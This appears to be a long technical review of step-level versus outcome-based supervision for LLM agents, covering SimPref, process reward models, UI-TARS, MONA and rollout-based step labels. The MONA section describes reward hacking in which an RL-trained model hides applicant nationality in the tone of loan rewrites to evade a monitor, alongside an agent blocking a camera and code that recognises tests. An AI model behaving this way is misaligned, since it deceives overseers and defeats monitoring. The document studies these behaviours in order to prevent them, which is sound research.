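Training closed a little over half of the average gap between the open models and the human reference. After both stages, Llama 8B scored higher on role fulfilment than any of the three larger models. Qwen 14B had the lowest mean of the trained models, even though it is the largest of them and scored higher than Qwen 7B before training. One possible reason is its more limited LoRA setting.

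SFT produced most of the improvement. Averaged over the three open models, the gains were:

| Measure | SFT over base | DPO over SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Location adherence | +0.50 | +0.21 |
| Temporal adherence | +0.70 | −0.04 |
| Role fulfilment | +0.58 | +0.05 |
| Requirement consistency | +0.74 | +0.01 |
| Interaction quality | +0.52 | +0.08 |

Across all five measures, SFT added 0.61 on average and DPO a further 0.06, so SFT accounts for about nine tenths of the total gain. DPO added almost nothing for Qwen 7B and a little under 0.1 for each of the other two models. It raised 10 of the 15 individual scores and lowered 5.

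Gao and colleagues suggest that DPO helps most when several candidates are plausible but differ in how well they fit the agent's information or the social situation. This would explain the gains in location adherence and interaction quality. But well over half of the total gain in location adherence comes from Llama 8B. Testing the explanation would require checking individual decisions, for example to see whether DPO improved the model's choices most where the candidates were close.

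The five measures aren't equally informative about whether an event works. In Tian and colleagues' hard events, a similar measure of consistency with an agent's daily requirements rose slightly, from 7.87 to 8.07, while role fulfilment more than halved. Agents can apparently follow their own instructions while the event fails. SFT's largest gain, on requirement consistency, may therefore be weaker evidence of coordination than its smaller gains on role fulfilment and location.

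### Changing only the importance scores

In another version, Gao and colleagues improved only the part of the agent that estimates the importance of memories. This tests how much the agent benefits from better importance scores alone. In the example of Ana's afternoon, a better score was enough to change the plan and get her to the rehearsal.

It made little difference in the simulated events. Averaged over the five measures, Qwen 14B and DeepSeek-v3.2 improved by about 0.1, while Qwen 7B, Llama 8B and GPT-4o got slightly worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that retrieval is only one part of the decision process, since an agent with the right memories can still plan badly or say the wrong thing. That seems right, but the test covers only the importance term, so it can't show how much an agent would gain if a person could correct all the retrieved memories.

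Qwen 14B gained 0.08 from the new importance scores alone and 0.09 from adding DPO to SFT. Gao and colleagues describe the gains from the new scores as small and inconsistent, and readers who accept this should be about as cautious about the gain from DPO.

### How the agents spent their time

The scores show little about how behaviour changed. For one model, Qwen 14B, Gao and colleagues sorted the agents' activities into six categories and compared the share of time spent on each before and after training. Event coordination rose from 8% to 36% and event participation from 2% to 13%. Idle or off-task behaviour fell from 31% to 22%, misleading interactions from 8% to 2%, and daily routines by 18 percentage points. The shares sum to 100%, so the remaining category, personal duties, must have fallen by about 6 points.

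The KL divergence between the agents' distribution and the human reference showed a large drop, from 0.610 to 0.084. Qwen 14B had the lowest scores of the three trained models, so Gao and colleagues don't seem to have chosen their best case. But the comparison covers only how much time agents spend on each kind of activity. An agent that spends the right amount of time inviting people but gives them all the wrong date has the same time shares as one that gives the right date.

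In one test event, an agent named Isabella was to host a coffee tasting at her café at 3 p.m. on 14 February, and the other agents didn't know the details. Before training, she invited nobody, another agent spread false information about the event, and no one came. After training, she told the people she met on 13 February, they passed on the correct details, and most of the participants attended. Gao and colleagues present the case as an illustration, not as statistical evidence.

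### Ten events are a small sample

The table of results has no standard errors, so readers can't tell directly which differences might be due to chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to estimate this for two models that take the same test, using how much the difference between their scores varies from question to question. If the questions come in related groups, the calculation must account for the groups, or the result will look too precise. In one reading test that Miller analysed, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by ignoring the groups.

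In SimPref the groups are the events. Each model has 30 runs, but three runs of the same coffee tasting share a host, a goal and a set of participants. Repeating an event reduces the effect of luck within it, but doesn't show how the model would do on other events. Comparing three models doesn't add events either, since all three were run on the same 10.

Let $\bar{d}$ be the average difference between two versions of a model over the 10 events, and $s$ the standard deviation of that difference from event to event. With so few events, a 95% confidence interval excludes zero only if

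$$|\bar{d}| > 2.26 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.72\,s$$

The factor 2.26 comes from the $t$-distribution and replaces the usual 1.96, which suits larger samples. Gao and colleagues don't give $s$, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to make each gain indistinguishable from zero. The threshold is 0.85 for the average SFT gain of 0.61, 0.30 for DPO's gain of 0.21 on location adherence, and 0.11 for DPO's gain of 0.08 on interaction quality.

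The gap between the untrained open models and the human reference is about 1.2, so a spread of 0.3 between events wouldn't be surprising. The SFT gain is probably real, at least as a change in the judges' scores. The evidence that DPO improves on SFT is weak for location adherence and almost nonexistent for the other four measures. Anyone with the individual scores could quickly calculate the intervals.

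### Judges that are related to what they judge

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored the runs, including those of their own agents, which could affect their ranking. Awuni and colleagues found that a judge from a model's own family supported its answers more than other judges did, by an average of 6.7 percentage points across four families of open models. Detecting this bias requires comparing judges on the same answers, because a strong model deserves high scores from every judge. GPT-5.2's first place among the models is therefore not evidence of bias by itself.

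There is also evidence that researchers have overstated this kind of bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at cases where a judge chose its own answer over a better one. They replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model and found that judges often chose the replacement too. This effect accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average. Judgements are often uncertain on questions that the judge can't answer well itself, which still reduces accuracy but doesn't favour any particular model.

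In the SimPref results, self-preference would mainly affect comparisons with GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-v3.2 and the human reference. It looks odd that DeepSeek-v3.2 with the new importance scores received 3.17 for interaction quality, above the human reference at 3.09. Either its agents talk to one another better than the people in the reference data do, or the judges reward something that people wouldn't.

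GPT-5.2 may favour the trained models because they learned from the text of GPT-4o, which comes from the same developer. This concern is more relevant than self-preference, which can't explain why a trained Qwen model beats an untrained one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Preference Leakage*. They trained pairs of student models on text from different generators and measured how far each generator, acting as judge, raised its own student's win rate above the average of the two judges. The excess was 23.6% when the same model was generator and judge, 8.9% when the judge came from the same series, and 2.8% when the judge was a more distant model in the same family.

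GPT-5.2 is a later generation than GPT-4o, so the lower figures are the better guide. The SimPref scores also suggest that the judges weren't just rewarding GPT-4o's style, because GPT-4o received only 2.30 for interaction quality and all three models trained on its text scored higher. Leakage may have added to the SFT gains, but it is unlikely to explain most of the rise in the average score from 2.02 to 2.62. An equally large gain with DeepSeek-v3.2 as the only judge would be good evidence against leakage through GPT-5.2.

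The size of the gains is more doubtful, because people may not share the judges' view of a trained social agent. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7B model to pursue social goals in conversation, using examples that GPT-4 had written or rated highly. On a set of hard tasks, GPT-4 as judge gave the trained model 5.71 out of 10 and GPT-4's own agent 5.89. Human raters agreed that training had improved the model, but they placed it much further behind GPT-4, with scores of 4.29 and 5.25. People chose the training examples in SimPref, which reduced the risk of fitting the model to a judge's tastes. Even so, the reported improvement is more credible than the reported closeness to human performance.

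A direct check would have people score some of the runs. *Sentipolis* (2026), another simulation of social agents, includes such a check. Linguists rated a subset of its results using the same instructions as the LLM judges, and their agreement with the judges was 0.825 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. This figure pools all the criteria. Agreement on individual criteria was lower, at 0.732 for the best and 0.626 for the next. Part of the pooled agreement presumably comes from people and models both scoring some criteria higher than others. For SimPref, agreement on each of the five measures would be more useful than a pooled figure, especially for measures where DPO has a small effect.

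### What the tests leave out

Gao and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models kept their general abilities. They suggest doing so with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and IFEval, a test of following instructions. Wang and colleagues ran MMLU on their social agent and found that it kept its question-answering ability. Small LoRA updates make serious damage less likely. But SimPref trains on a narrow range of outputs, many of them in fixed formats, so a developer who wanted to use the model for anything else would need to check its general abilities first.

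The test events also take place in the same kind of town as the training events, with the same modules and the same split between hosts and participants. The results show that the models can handle new events of a familiar kind, but not whether the training would help an agent with a different design or in a different environment. It is also unclear whether the training needed all 57,239 pairs, since Gao and colleagues didn't train on smaller subsets.

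### Whether local labels make agents short-sighted

In three-day simulations, the trained agents spent more time on coordination and participation, and their behaviour moved closer to the human reference. Gao and colleagues argue that these results answer the worry that labelling steps one at a time will teach the model to make each step look good and neglect the longer task.

Training on human judgements of intermediate steps might lead agents to repeat a few actions that annotators liked, or to give up later benefits for immediate ones. The time shares are fairly good evidence against the first problem for Qwen 14B, because an agent that repeated a few actions would be unlikely to match the human distribution so closely. The evidence against the second is weaker. Isabella's invitations on 13 February brought benefits a day later, so the trained model can clearly take some steps whose value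 comes afterwards. But the untrained model often failed to pursue the event at all, and an agent can improve a great deal on that and still be short-sighted.

The decision context also states the long-term goal at every step, which makes it easy to keep in mind. An annotator needs little foresight to prefer "invite Tom to the tasting" to "wipe the counter". A harder test would include events where the step that looks best now makes a later one fail. For example, a host might use up the coffee on early visitors and have none left for the tasting. The test would also need a second model, trained on the same decisions with labels based on how the event turned out. Gao and colleagues compared their trained models with untrained ones and with larger models, so their results don't show whether outcome-based labels would have produced agents that plan further ahead. They propose combining the two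 kinds of label in future work.

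## The case for having people judge each step

Labels based on how an event turned out might teach an agent to plan further ahead, but the labeller must know whether the run succeeded and which decisions determined the result. People who favour judging each step point out that developers often know neither, and that a person can frequently see a mistake as the agent makes it.

The longer a run is, the less we can learn from its failure. Suppose an agent has to take 64 steps, roughly the average in the software-engineering runs that Zhang cites, and a single error ruins the run. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it succeeds in $0.99^{64}$, or about 53%, of its runs. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds in about 4%. Nearly every run is then labelled "failed", and the label gives almost no information about any one decision. This is a simplification, because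 real agents sometimes recover from errors, but *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same compounding. In its collection of more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude agents on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, planning and memory errors became dominant as the tasks grew longer.

In one of their examples, an agent migrating a database deletes the backup before it has finished transferring the data. An engineer who sees that step can reject it without waiting for the migration to fail. If the migration happens to work, a label based on the outcome would mark the whole run as good, including the deletion, which nobody would want the agent to repeat.

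Some tasks also have no result that anyone could check in time. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought (2022) give long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research as examples. They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers break a task into parts that people understand and supervise the reasoning steps directly, while at the other they optimise the whole system for its final results. A business adviser trained on outcomes would learn to make whichever trades and hiring decisions looked good once the returns came in. One trained on process would imitate decisions that a human supervisor, with help from AI tools, judged to be good before the results were known.

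### Two experiments in mathematics

The first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback used school arithmetic, where a program can check the answer and people can check the working. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 7,118 word problems. One version learned to imitate complete human-written solutions. Another generated its own solutions from a prompt containing five worked examples, then trained on those that reached the right answer. At test time each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

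Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models. The outcome model learned to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. For the step model, annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that was false or that made the right answer unreachable unless the solver undid it. They produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

| How the solver learned | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
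|---|---|---|---|
| From right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From human solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two training methods gave similar numbers of wrong answers, and the version trained on right answers needed only one to four tokens of human labelling per problem, compared with hundreds for a full solution. But that version was much more likely to reach a right answer through a faulty step. In one solution, it counted face masks correctly while stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

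These results are better evidence for human-written steps than for human judgements of steps. The step reward model improved on the outcome reward model by 0.9 percentage points in the last column, or about two of the 200 solutions that annotators checked for each model. It also started from the outcome model's weights, because there were few human labels. When Uesato and colleagues used each reward model to train the solver further, the outcome model gave slightly better results (3.4% faulty against 3.8%). The outcome model had apparently learned to check the working, since its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other domains bad behaviour can improve the measured result, for instance when an assistant manipulates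 users into reporting that they are satisfied.

A much larger experiment favoured step labels more clearly. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions that a model based on GPT-4 had written to competition-level problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but ended in a wrong answer. They estimated that this selection made the labels 2.6 times as efficient.

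The finished step model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The outcome model had trained on a different set of solutions, about ten times as large, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on smaller models, using the large step model in place of human labellers. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think the reason is credit assignment. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so a label that locates the error adds much more information than one that only marks the solution wrong. They also suggest that Uesato and colleagues saw little difference because they had few step labels.

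Neither experiment trained an agent with DPO. Lightman and colleagues trained only the reward model and left the solver, the model that wrote the solutions, unchanged. Uesato and colleagues did train the solver. In the version based on step labels, the solver proposed 96 candidates for each step, the reward model kept the best, and the solver was then trained to imitate the resulting solution. This resembles SFT on accepted steps, except that a reward model chose the steps instead of an annotator.

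The labellers also had help that people judging an agent usually lack. In the first experiment they could see a reference solution, and in the second they knew the correct final answer. The results therefore show that people can locate errors when they know the correct answer. An annotator deciding whether Ana should invite a neighbour now or later has no reference solution or known answer to check against.

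In an early phase of Lightman and colleagues' work, which supplied about 5% of the labels, labellers chose among alternatives at every step and the solution continued from an acceptable one. Many solutions got stuck in long sequences of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress. Asking only whether a step is correct is evidently not enough, which matters for agents too. Gao and colleagues' instructions address this by also asking whether an output advances the agent's goal.

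### Models take over the labelling

Human labels on this scale are expensive, and much later work has tried to do without them. *ScalePRM* (2025) calls expert labelling of every step prohibitively expensive at scale and has models generate the labels without reference answers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers who extended step reward models to agents had to estimate from eventual outcomes whether an action was correct, because the correctness of a single action is less clear-cut than that of a step in mathematics.

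People now often check a sample of a model's labels instead. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models that search for documents before answering, used the language model QwQ-32B to label the steps. The research team labelled 50 runs by hand and agreed with it on 84% of steps. In a second check, by a more capable model, Cohen's kappa was 0.82 for final answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for the reasoning in between, which is barely better than chance. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that check, and *PRO-Step* attributes the disagreement to how subjective it is to decide whether a thought adds useful information. An agent's plans and reflections are closer to those reasoning steps than to final answers, so replacing people with a model looks least safe for judging them, though people might disagree about them almost as much.

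### Correcting an agent that uses a computer

Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance made the fullest use of human step judgements in a practical agent. In *UI-TARS*, they trained models to operate computers and phones as a person would. At each step the model receives a screenshot, writes a short thought and then produces an action, such as clicking at particular coordinates or typing text.

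Such agents usually learn from demonstrations in which people complete tasks without mistakes. An agent trained only on these doesn't learn what to do after an error, and may keep clicking an unresponsive button. Qin and colleagues therefore let their model attempt tasks on hundreds of virtual computers and had annotators correct the recordings of its attempts.

Suppose the task is to bookmark a web page and the model clicks the button that closes it. The annotator marks this as the error, at step $\tau$, and writes the thought and action that the model should have produced, which here means clicking the bookmark button. The corrected and original outputs form a preference pair:

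$$x = (\text{task}, o_1, t_1, a_1, \ldots, o_\tau), \qquad y^- = (t_\tau, a_\tau), \qquad y^+ = (t_\tau^*, a_\tau^*)$$

Here $o$ is a screenshot, $t$ a thought and $a$ an action, and the asterisks mark what the annotator wrote.

The annotator then treats the mistake as having happened and corrects the next step too. The page is now closed, so the right move is to reopen it and try again, and the new thought has to acknowledge the error. This gives another pair, whose context includes the mistake:

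$$x' = (x, t_\tau, a_\tau, o_{\tau+1}), \qquad y'^- = (t_{\tau+1}, a_{\tau+1}), \qquad y'^+ = (t_{\tau+1}^*, a_{\tau+1}^*)$$

The model learns from the first pair not to close the page, and from the second to click "reopen" if it has. Clicking "reopen" would be pointless in the first context because the page is still open.

Qin and colleagues first used the corrections for SFT, calculating the loss only on the corrected steps. The mistaken click stays in the context of the recovery example, but the model isn't trained to repeat it. They then trained the resulting model on the pairs with DPO.

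The rejected outputs in UI-TARS are the trained model's own mistakes, unlike SimPref's, which GPT-4o wrote. Training on each pair therefore lowers the probability of a mistake the model makes. However, annotators have to find each error as well as correct it.

### Judging while the agent works

ByteDance changed the procedure for the next version of the agent. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), correcting recordings is inefficient because it reveals a weakness only after the task has failed. Annotators now work during a live run. At each decision, the latest model proposes several actions with its reasoning, and the annotator either accepts one or replaces them with a better thought and action. The virtual computer carries out the choice, and the model proposes its next actions from the resulting screen. ByteDance periodically replaces the model and the set of tasks so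 annotators keep correcting the current model's weaknesses.

The interface is much like SimPref's, except that the candidates come from the model being trained. The report describes the resulting data as strictly on-policy, meaning it covers the situations the current model gets into by itself. That seems too strong, because whenever an annotator overrides the model, the run continues from a state the model might not have reached alone. Overriding a mistake before it happens also removes the chance to show how to recover from it, which was the purpose of the second kind of pair in UI-TARS.

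ByteDance also collected people's reasoning as they worked. In a pilot study, annotators asked to explain actions they had already recorded found it nearly impossible to reconstruct their thinking. The company then installed a tool on annotators' own computers and asked them to think aloud as they completed tasks. Some were experts, and others were novices whose attempts to use unfamiliar software provided examples of trial and error. The pilot study is some evidence that people should give their reasons for a step as they take it, though a language model rewrote the think-aloud transcripts before training.

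UI-TARS-2 uses human step judgements to prepare the agent for training on outcomes. The accepted and corrected steps go into SFT, and reinforcement learning follows, with rewards that depend mainly on whether the task succeeded. Where no program can check success, a version of the model itself scores the run from the text history and the last five screenshots. In the first version of UI-TARS, the final training stage also used human step judgements.

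### Why approved steps might be safer

Some advocates prefer to keep human judgement in that final role even where outcomes are easy to measure. They worry about *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Ought argues that, in the long run, supervising the process helps to avoid catastrophes caused by systems that game their outcome measures. *Thoughts on process based supervision*, a forum post about the proposal, reports that the writer Holden Karnofsky got the idea mainly from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

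Uesato and colleagues give a simple version of the argument, using an assistant that talks to the same users for months and whose developers train it to maximise their total satisfaction. The assistant could raise its score by gradually steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action as it happens, and an action earns only its own rating, then it gets no reward for changing what users will want next month. The assistant might still influence people, but training would no longer favour actions for doing so.

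Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its own reward plus the rewards that follow it:

$$\max_{a_i}\; r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops the sum and adds an approval term:

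$$\max_{a_i}\; r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer approves of steps that should help later, but it learns only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. For this to work, the overseer must base its approval on a prediction rather than on the action's observed results.

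The method targets hacks that need at least two steps. The early step brings no reward until the later one is taken, so an agent that gets no credit for later rewards has no reason to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this claim. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has no incentive to control any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The proof concerns what training rewards, and they note that a model could still pursue such hacks for other reasons.

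SFT and DPO on step labels share this short horizon. The DPO loss compares two outputs from the same context and includes no reward from later steps. If annotators judge from the decision context alone, a step gets no credit for secretly setting up a later success. This is an inference from the form of the loss, because Farquhar and colleagues used reinforcement learning rather than SFT or DPO. The argument also depends on how people make the labels. UI-TARS annotators could see the recorded run and take its consequences into account. UI-TARS-2 annotators choose before the action takes effect, which fits the argument better. However, the later training on outcomes again gives the agent a reason to plan for final rewards.

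### An experiment with loan applications

In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model handled invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewrite. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers biased the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's nationality every time, but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. An agent could therefore score best by conveying the nationality in the rewrite without the monitor detecting it.

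Ordinary reinforcement learning produced such an agent. It almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than an agent could without knowing the applicant's nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The information was hidden in the tone of its rewrites, which described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably but described the same figures with concern when an otherwise identical applicant was English.

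The MONA agent received the same rewards, but the reward for the final decision didn't count towards the rewriting step. It scored about as well as is possible without the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference. Both results held across five training runs.

Another version of the experiment based approval on consequences. After each rewrite, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval for the rewrite. The rewrites gradually came to reflect nationality again, because the agent learned to write in a tone the frozen model would respond to, so shortening the horizon didn't help once approval depended on what happened next.

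The experiment provides less evidence about the value of good approval. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality. The shorter horizon evidently prevented the hack. The setting, with two steps and an artificial bias, is also very different from that of an agent that works for hours, and none of the language-model experiments in *MONA* has more than two steps.

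### What the overseer can't foresee

Farquhar and colleagues concede that their method, MONA, may reduce performance. Almost by definition, an agent trained with it earns less of the measured reward than one trained to maximise that reward. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer who approved only of moves that made sense would have rejected it. Go has a perfect measure of success, so the surprising strategy was a good one. With a flawed measure, a surprising strategy may instead exploit the flaw, and people may be unable to tell whether it does. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought the trade-off wasn't worthwhile for then-current systems and recommended better monitoring first.

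The method also doesn't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as a chatbot flattering a user to get immediate approval. In another of their experiments, where an agent writes tests and then code to pass them, the agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. They advise developers to make each step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately. An agent that acts in very large steps could do serious harm within a single step.

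Critics can also object that an approval is only as good as the overseer's foresight. The agent will learn a harmful step if it looks sensible to the overseer, and won't learn an unusual step if the overseer doesn't see why it would help. Uesato and colleagues make a similar point about computer chips, where a program can optimise a layout for power use and area, but a person would need detailed expert knowledge to approve each design decision.

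Farquhar and colleagues tested imperfect approval in a small grid world, where an agent should push one block into a hole but can earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. As they added noise to the approval, the agent had to look more steps ahead to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, there was some number of steps at which it did the task without blocking the camera. So approval doesn't have to be perfect, but when it is weak, developers have to restore some of the long-range optimisation that the method was meant to remove.

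Overseers could also ask for help, for example from a research team or a prediction market. But traders who noticed the nationality hidden in a loan summary might correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it.

Some kinds of steps require more foresight to judge than others. An annotator needs little to see that an agent shouldn't close a page it has to bookmark. But 39.5% of SimPref's pairs concern importance scores for memories, and to judge one of those well, an annotator has to anticipate which later decisions will depend on the memory.

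## The case for judging a step by what follows it

A developer who can rerun a simulation doesn't need anyone to predict which decisions will depend on a memory. The developer could copy the town on the evening Ana hears about the rehearsal, store the memory with a score of 2 in some copies and 8 in others, and run every copy until the next afternoon. If Ana gets to the rehearsal more often with the 8, then 8 was the better score, even if an annotator would have disagreed.

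On this view, a step is good if the agent succeeds more often continuing from it than from the alternatives. A strong argument for this view is that developers care about plans, memory scores and reflections because of what they lead to, so an annotator's approval is at best a prediction of those results. An annotator may approve an elegant plan that this particular agent can't carry out, or reject an odd-looking step that works, like AlphaGo's move 37.

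### Estimating the value of a step

For a task that either succeeds or fails, the value of taking step $y$ in state $s$ is a success rate:

$$Q^{\pi}(s, y) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{take } y \text{ in } s, \text{ then follow } \pi)$$

This is the $Q(s,a)$ in the definition of advantage, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. To estimate it, a developer restores the state, takes the step and lets a model finish the run $N$ times. Each of these rollouts ends in a result $R_i$ of 1 or 0, and the estimate is the share that succeed:

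$$\hat{Q}(s, y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) calls the model that finishes the run the *completer*. A step's value depends partly on the completer, since a plan that a strong model could carry out may be useless to a weak one.

A handful of rollouts gives a rough estimate of a step's success rate. If the true rate is $p$, the standard error with $N$ rollouts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. If two steps' estimates have similar standard errors, the standard error of their difference is about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, because both estimates contribute error.

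| Rollouts per step | Standard error of one value | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Suppose one step has a true success rate of 60% and another 40%. With five rollouts each, the better step has more successes 63% of the time, the same number 20% of the time and fewer 17% of the time. If the developer discards the ties, about 79% of the remaining preference pairs rank the better step first. These errors are random, so they partly cancel over thousands of pairs, unlike errors caused by an annotator's consistent habits.

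### Comparing the agent's step with an expert's

Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) based a training method for agents, called IPR, on this estimate in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*. They tested it on three kinds of task: shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), querying a database (InterCodeSQL) and doing household chores in a text-based world (ALFWorld). They first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate successful runs by GPT-4. Then they placed the trained agent at each point along those runs and let it choose its own next action.

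From each such point, a frozen copy of the agent completed five rollouts after GPT-4's action and five after the agent's. Xiong and colleagues counted the agent's action as a mistake if its estimated value was lower than that of GPT-4's action by more than a set margin and the agent's own run also ended with a lower reward. On ALFWorld, where tasks either pass or fail, the margin was 0.5, so GPT-4's action had to lead to at least three more successes out of five. If both actions had a 50% chance of leading to success, a gap that large in GPT-4's favour would arise by chance in 5.5% of comparisons. On WebShop, which gives partial credit, the margin was only 0.01.

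Each resulting pair spans more than one step, comparing everything GPT-4 did from that point on with everything the agent did. The rollouts locate the mistake, but the DPO loss covers the rest of the run, so IPR resembles methods such as hierarchical preference learning that deliberately compare stretches of a run. Xiong and colleagues added this loss to a DPO loss on whole runs and an SFT loss on successful runs, and repeated the procedure for several rounds.

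| Training of Llama-2-7B | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 | 60.6 |
| DPO on whole runs (ETO) | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 | 66.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 69.4 |

These are the best scores IPR and ETO reached in any round. On WebShop, IPR scored 68.2, 71.3 and 68.1 in its last three rounds, so the choice of round matters about as much as the choice of method. But IPR also beat ETO by 2.3 to 5.8 points with three other base models on both WebShop and InterCodeSQL, so its advantage is unlikely to be luck. Removing the step-level loss lowered IPR's WebShop score to 66.4.

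Xiong and colleagues also checked their labels against an extended version of WebShop's scoring rule, which rates each page by how close it brings the agent to the right product. Up to 82% of the pairs had the same order under this rule as under the rollouts. Training took 5.3 hours, compared with 2.5 for ETO. That is practical, but the expert runs on WebShop were short, with at most 10 turns.

### Doing without some of the rollouts

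Training a model to predict the rollout results can save time. Xiong and colleagues trained one on 70,000 actions they had already scored. With its predictions in place of new rollouts, Llama-2-7B scored 68.9 on WebShop, about a third of the way from ETO's score to IPR's.

*STeCa* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared three sources of step scores in ALFWorld and VirtualHome, another simulation of household tasks. Its method treated an action as a deviation if its estimated value was below that of the expert action just before it, because in a good run the chance of success rises as the agent gets nearer the goal. GPT-4o then wrote a thought in which the agent recognised the mistake and returned to the expert's action, and the agent was trained on the corrected run.

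With five rollouts per step, the agent succeeded on 70.9% of tasks, averaged over the four test sets. The average was 70.2% when GPT-4o scored the steps instead, and 69.3% when a trained reward model did. On ALFWorld's new tasks, the gap between rollouts and GPT-4o was less than two tasks out of 134. Both alternatives still relied on rollouts, since GPT-4o's prompt included examples that rollouts had scored and the reward model learned entirely from such scores. The experiment therefore shows that a model can extend rollout labels to more steps with less computation than running more rollouts, but leaves open whether a model could have produced them unaided.

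The comparison may also favour GPT-4o because the rollout labels were so noisy. Wang and colleagues set the threshold for a deviation at zero, so any measured drop in the success rate counted as one. If an action leaves the chance of success at one half, comparing five rollouts before it with five after will make it look like a deviation 38% of the time. Which model wrote the corrections mattered more than where the scores came from. When the small agent wrote the reflective thoughts instead of GPT-4o, the average fell to 68.0%.

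Another approach uses no extra rollouts at all. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, rank complete runs by their outcomes and train a second model on the ranked pairs with DPO. The log-probability of a run is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, so the implicit reward for the run splits into one reward per step:

$$r_\phi(o_{1:t}, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}$$

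Here $x$ is the task, $o_{1:t}$ the history up to step $t$, $\pi_\phi$ the second model and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ a recent copy of the agent. An action's reward is positive if training on successful runs has made the action more likely. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent on both these step rewards and the outcome.

This method also works where no program can check the result. In simulated social conversations, the method raised goal completion by up to 14% when copies of the agent talked to each other and 48% when the agent talked to GPT-4o. GPT-4o also scored how far each agent achieved its goal. The method's weakness is that the model could credit the wrong step and still fit a comparison of two runs, because the comparison constrains only the sum of each run's step rewards. Only comparisons among many runs that share some steps and differ in others can correct this.

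### Steps that turn a failure into a success

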